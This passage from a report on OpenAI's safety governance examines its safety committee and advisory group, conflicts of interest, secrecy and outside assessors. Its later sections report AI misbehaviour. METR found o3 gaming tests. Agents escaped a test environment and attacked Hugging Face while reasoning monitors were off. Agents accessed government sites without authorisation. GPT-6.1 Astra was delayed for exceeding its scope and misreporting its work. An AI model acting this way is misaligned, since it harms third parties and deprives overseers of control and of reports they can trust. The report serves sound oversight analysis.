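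The critics also point to personal interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites material from the Musk lawsuit to claim that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal equity in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. D'Angelo is the only one of the three on the safety committee. The paper describes such dealings as part of a pattern of "self-dealing", but it does not show that D'Angelo took part in approving the contract or that his shares affected a safety decision. The shares are linked to releases only indirectly, because Cerebras, as a supplier, could benefit if OpenAI grows faster.

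Altman's financial interests matter because he approves releases and appoints the advisory group. *OpenAI Report Card* puts his personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

Kolter has two jobs in industry besides his university post. When he joined the board, OpenAI disclosed that he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, a startup working on AI safety and security. A speaker biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, also calls him a co-founder of the startup. A security firm could gain or lose business depending on how much testing AI developers do, and Kolter's committee can require more of it at OpenAI. These sources don't mention any work by Gray Swan for OpenAI or give any sign that Kolter has used his position to help the firm.

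OpenAI does not appear to have published a recusal rule covering either job. Not For Private Gain notes that the company has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. However, the OpenAI Foundation disclosed Christiano's recusals in his government job, and the company's protocols for its outside assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

In Kolter's defence, people who understand AI security usually have ties to the industry, and his work has exposed flaws in OpenAI's product. The Bradford Era (2024) reported that in 2023 he and the team behind Gray Swan got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own ..." he told the paper when he joined the board. His expertise is a good reason to have him on the committee, but not a reason to keep the recusal rules secret.

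### Secret proceedings

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, Kolter refused to say whether the committee had acted, which left the objection unanswered. His testimony in May 2026 about two formal requests for delay partly addressed it.

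The details of those requests and the documents that define the committee's powers remain secret. A Chinese report on Christiano's appointment, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

Some secrecy is justified. Staff may speak more frankly to directors if their words will not be made public, and a detailed account of why the committee held back a model could show attackers the model's weaknesses. Regulators also have access that the public lacks. Under the 2025 terms, senior executives of the Group must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The terms do not give the safety committee its own regular meeting with the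 regulators.

Not For Private Gain has proposed that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of how the committee reached each important decision. That would allow a check on the committee without making its discussions public. The argument that confidentiality protects candid discussion is much weaker for bare results. Kolter gave the number of formal delays in open court, and OpenAI could publish that number every year.

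### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact:

- **Does the chief executive ever overrule the advisory group?** OpenAI has not published a count of the recommendations he has accepted and rejected. Even a perfect record of acceptance would be hard to interpret, because the group might be giving good advice that he follows or advice it knows he will accept.
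- **Does the safety committee learn of problems in time?** OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief it on major releases, but dangers can also arise during training and testing. Not For Private Gain has asked when the committee heard about the failures of containment that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Has the committee stopped anything?** Beyond the delays Kolter described, the public does not know whether it has ever refused a release outright, or prevailed over a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

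## What happened when the oversight was tested

Since 2024, OpenAI has faced several disputes over its safety testing, lost control of its own agents, and held back a new model. These events are the best evidence on whether the chief executive follows the advisory group's advice, and whether the safety committee learns of problems in time and acts on them. In most cases, however, neither body's role is known.

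### Disputes over testing, 2024 to early 2026

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The safety committee could not have intervened, because the board formed it two weeks after the launch. The advisory group was already part of the framework, but its role in the launch is not public. If the report is right, it supports the critics' complaint that the framework does not guarantee evaluators enough time.

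*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony in Musk's lawsuit from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board's pre-release review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a competing company, but she gave this evidence under oath. Harrison Dupré does not name the board, so it may not have been the advisory group. The advisory group has a similar weakness, however, because the chief executive is allowed to decide without it.

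OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. Its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini states that the advisory group reviewed the test results and found both models below the High threshold in every tracked area. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, complained that it had been rushed. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time than it had with the earlier o1, and it still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. The group did its formal job in this case, but it could have learned more from METR's work if OpenAI had given METR more time.

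In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the group argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned action by such a model, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. Not For Private Gain lists the release among its reasons to doubt that OpenAI follows the framework consistently.

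The advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so it should have had to choose between these two readings. Neither it nor the safety committee appears to have said publicly which one it used. The case therefore supports the critics' complaint about secrecy but does not show that OpenAI broke its rules.

In May 2026, Kolter described the two formal requests for delay, so they too must have been made before that summer's events. Outsiders cannot tell whether either request concerned one of the disputed releases.

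### The attack on Hugging Face and the Preparedness team

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

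- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand how serious this was.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests.
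- After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group is known to have had any other role. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the incident. They published their own investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

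This case is the strongest evidence for the critics' argument about information. The committee can demand any report, but the staff who saw the warning signs thought they were minor, and a director would have had little reason to ask about them. The case is weaker evidence against the directors' independence, since nobody has shown that they knew about the problem and ignored it.

The attack also showed a limit of any review just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The advisory group, however, does most of its work at deployment.

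A few days before the attack, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving. Not For Private Gain counts this among the warning signs but does not give his reasons or link his departure to either oversight body. By September, Saachi Jain held the post.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which prepared the advisory group's evidence, at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

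As Constantin notes, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The two accounts differ over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin argued in the original article that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

According to OpenAI's account, the advisory group's evidence now presumably comes from the three research leads under Jain. The company does not appear to have said who combines their findings into the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. If nobody below Jain does this, the advisory group may be one of the few places where anyone considers the three areas together. Its members would then need to notice risks that span more than one area, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to interfere with AI research.

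### The training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising the model's protections "at the moment of need" even though the framework called for setting standards in advance.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The following week, on 28 September, it said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

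OpenAI said the model did not stay well enough within the scope of what it was authorised to do and did not report back accurately enough to the user. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the company had not defined either term. He took staying within scope to mean that a model should pursue its task only by permitted means. For example, an agent asked to repair a program should not use a password it happens to find to get into another system. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, took accurate reporting to mean that the model tells the user what it really did and what it could not complete.

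The failings are worse in combination because a user can often undo an unauthorised action if the agent admits to it, but a false report may keep the user from finding out. Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI has not published this standard in a form that would let outsiders judge how far the model fell short.

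Both failings bear on the Safeguards Report, which must cover the danger of a model acting on its own, though neither is one of the framework's three tracked capabilities. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as capable. A model that good at hacking could cause severe harm if it overstepped its instructions and misreported what it did. So the advisory group should have reviewed the model if the release got that far, and the safety committee could have stopped the release in any case.

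Who made the decision is not public. The Associated Press attributes it to OpenAI as a company and says researchers had raised the concerns. Jain is the only official it quotes on the reasons, and it doesn't mention the advisory group or the safety committee. Jain's staff may have held the model back before the group saw it, the group may have recommended a delay that Altman accepted, or the committee may have required one.

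The public explanation best fits an internal decision, because it came from a manager and described a shortfall that her own researchers had found. But the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so its absence from the announcement is only weak evidence that it stayed out of the decision. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, after arguing that OpenAI should slow down where necessary. The timing suggests he may have played a part in the delay, but no public evidence connects him to it.

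The case does show that OpenAI can refuse to release an important model on safety grounds, even when no numerical threshold requires it. The delay also had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want a new model to show. This counts against the view that the company's safety process always gives way to its launch schedule.

The delay is much weaker evidence that anyone can restrain Altman, the chief executive. He was already calling for the industry to slow down, and technology companies were under pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting of AI executives the day after the announcement. Altman therefore had his own reasons to accept a delay, and there is no sign that anyone had to overrule him.

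Barez welcomed the decision but told Science Media Centre that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. He added that people cannot tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm.

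Barez also warned that if OpenAI trains the model until it passes the tests it failed, the underlying problem may remain. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests, and the advisory group could ask for this before it recommends a release.

OpenAI kept the model back for some time. In early November, its *Safety* news page listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and linked to a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, but the newest Astra on the page was still GPT-6. OpenAI had therefore gone ahead with other 6.1 models while holding back Astra, which suggests that it assessed each model separately.

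### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni a week before their October 2026 letter to the two oversight bodies. All three had worked on evidence that those bodies need. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni had worked on tests for misaligned behaviour.

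In the letter, Korbak and colleagues answer several accusations that were circulating at the time, though they do not quote OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. They deny leaking information to The Information for an article about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and they deny dealing with outside organisations beyond what their jobs allowed. They write that Korbak followed OpenAI's policies at the time, while the company was still developing its rules for the investigation, and that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

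Another accusation concerned an executive's email. Wang had been given access for recruiting and, according to the letter, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also mention rumours about a shared memo meant for the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

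Outsiders cannot tell from the letter alone whether the researchers broke clear confidentiality rules or whether, as they say, OpenAI punished them for conduct it had recently accepted. Dismissal for a clear breach would show little about oversight, since any company developing dangerous technology has to protect its secrets, but punishment for accepted conduct would support their warning that former colleagues are afraid to speak. Neither the safety committee nor the advisory group appears to have replied publicly.

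In the letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion between its staff and outside experts. They feared in particular that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR.

### Outside assessors and the safety committee

METR was one of four organisations in the pilot of embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more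 like contract work.

The pilot gives the safety committee a new, clearly defined role. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a disagreement over access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

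This partly answers the objection that the directors depend on management for their information. Kolter and his colleagues will be able to read what an outside group found, including details that OpenAI keeps from the public. But management still controls much of what the assessors can look at:

- OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
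- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Transluce and Apollo have some protections in return. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company refused. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

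Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Von Arx argued that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

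OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners, but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

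The first results will take months. Transluce began its six weeks in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo is examining whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether models attempt it in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

Access was already in dispute by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Apollo has the same right of appeal as Transluce, it could appeal to the safety committee, which would then have to decide whether to press management for more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*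 (2026) had warned in September that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access they need or their findings have little influence on real decisions.
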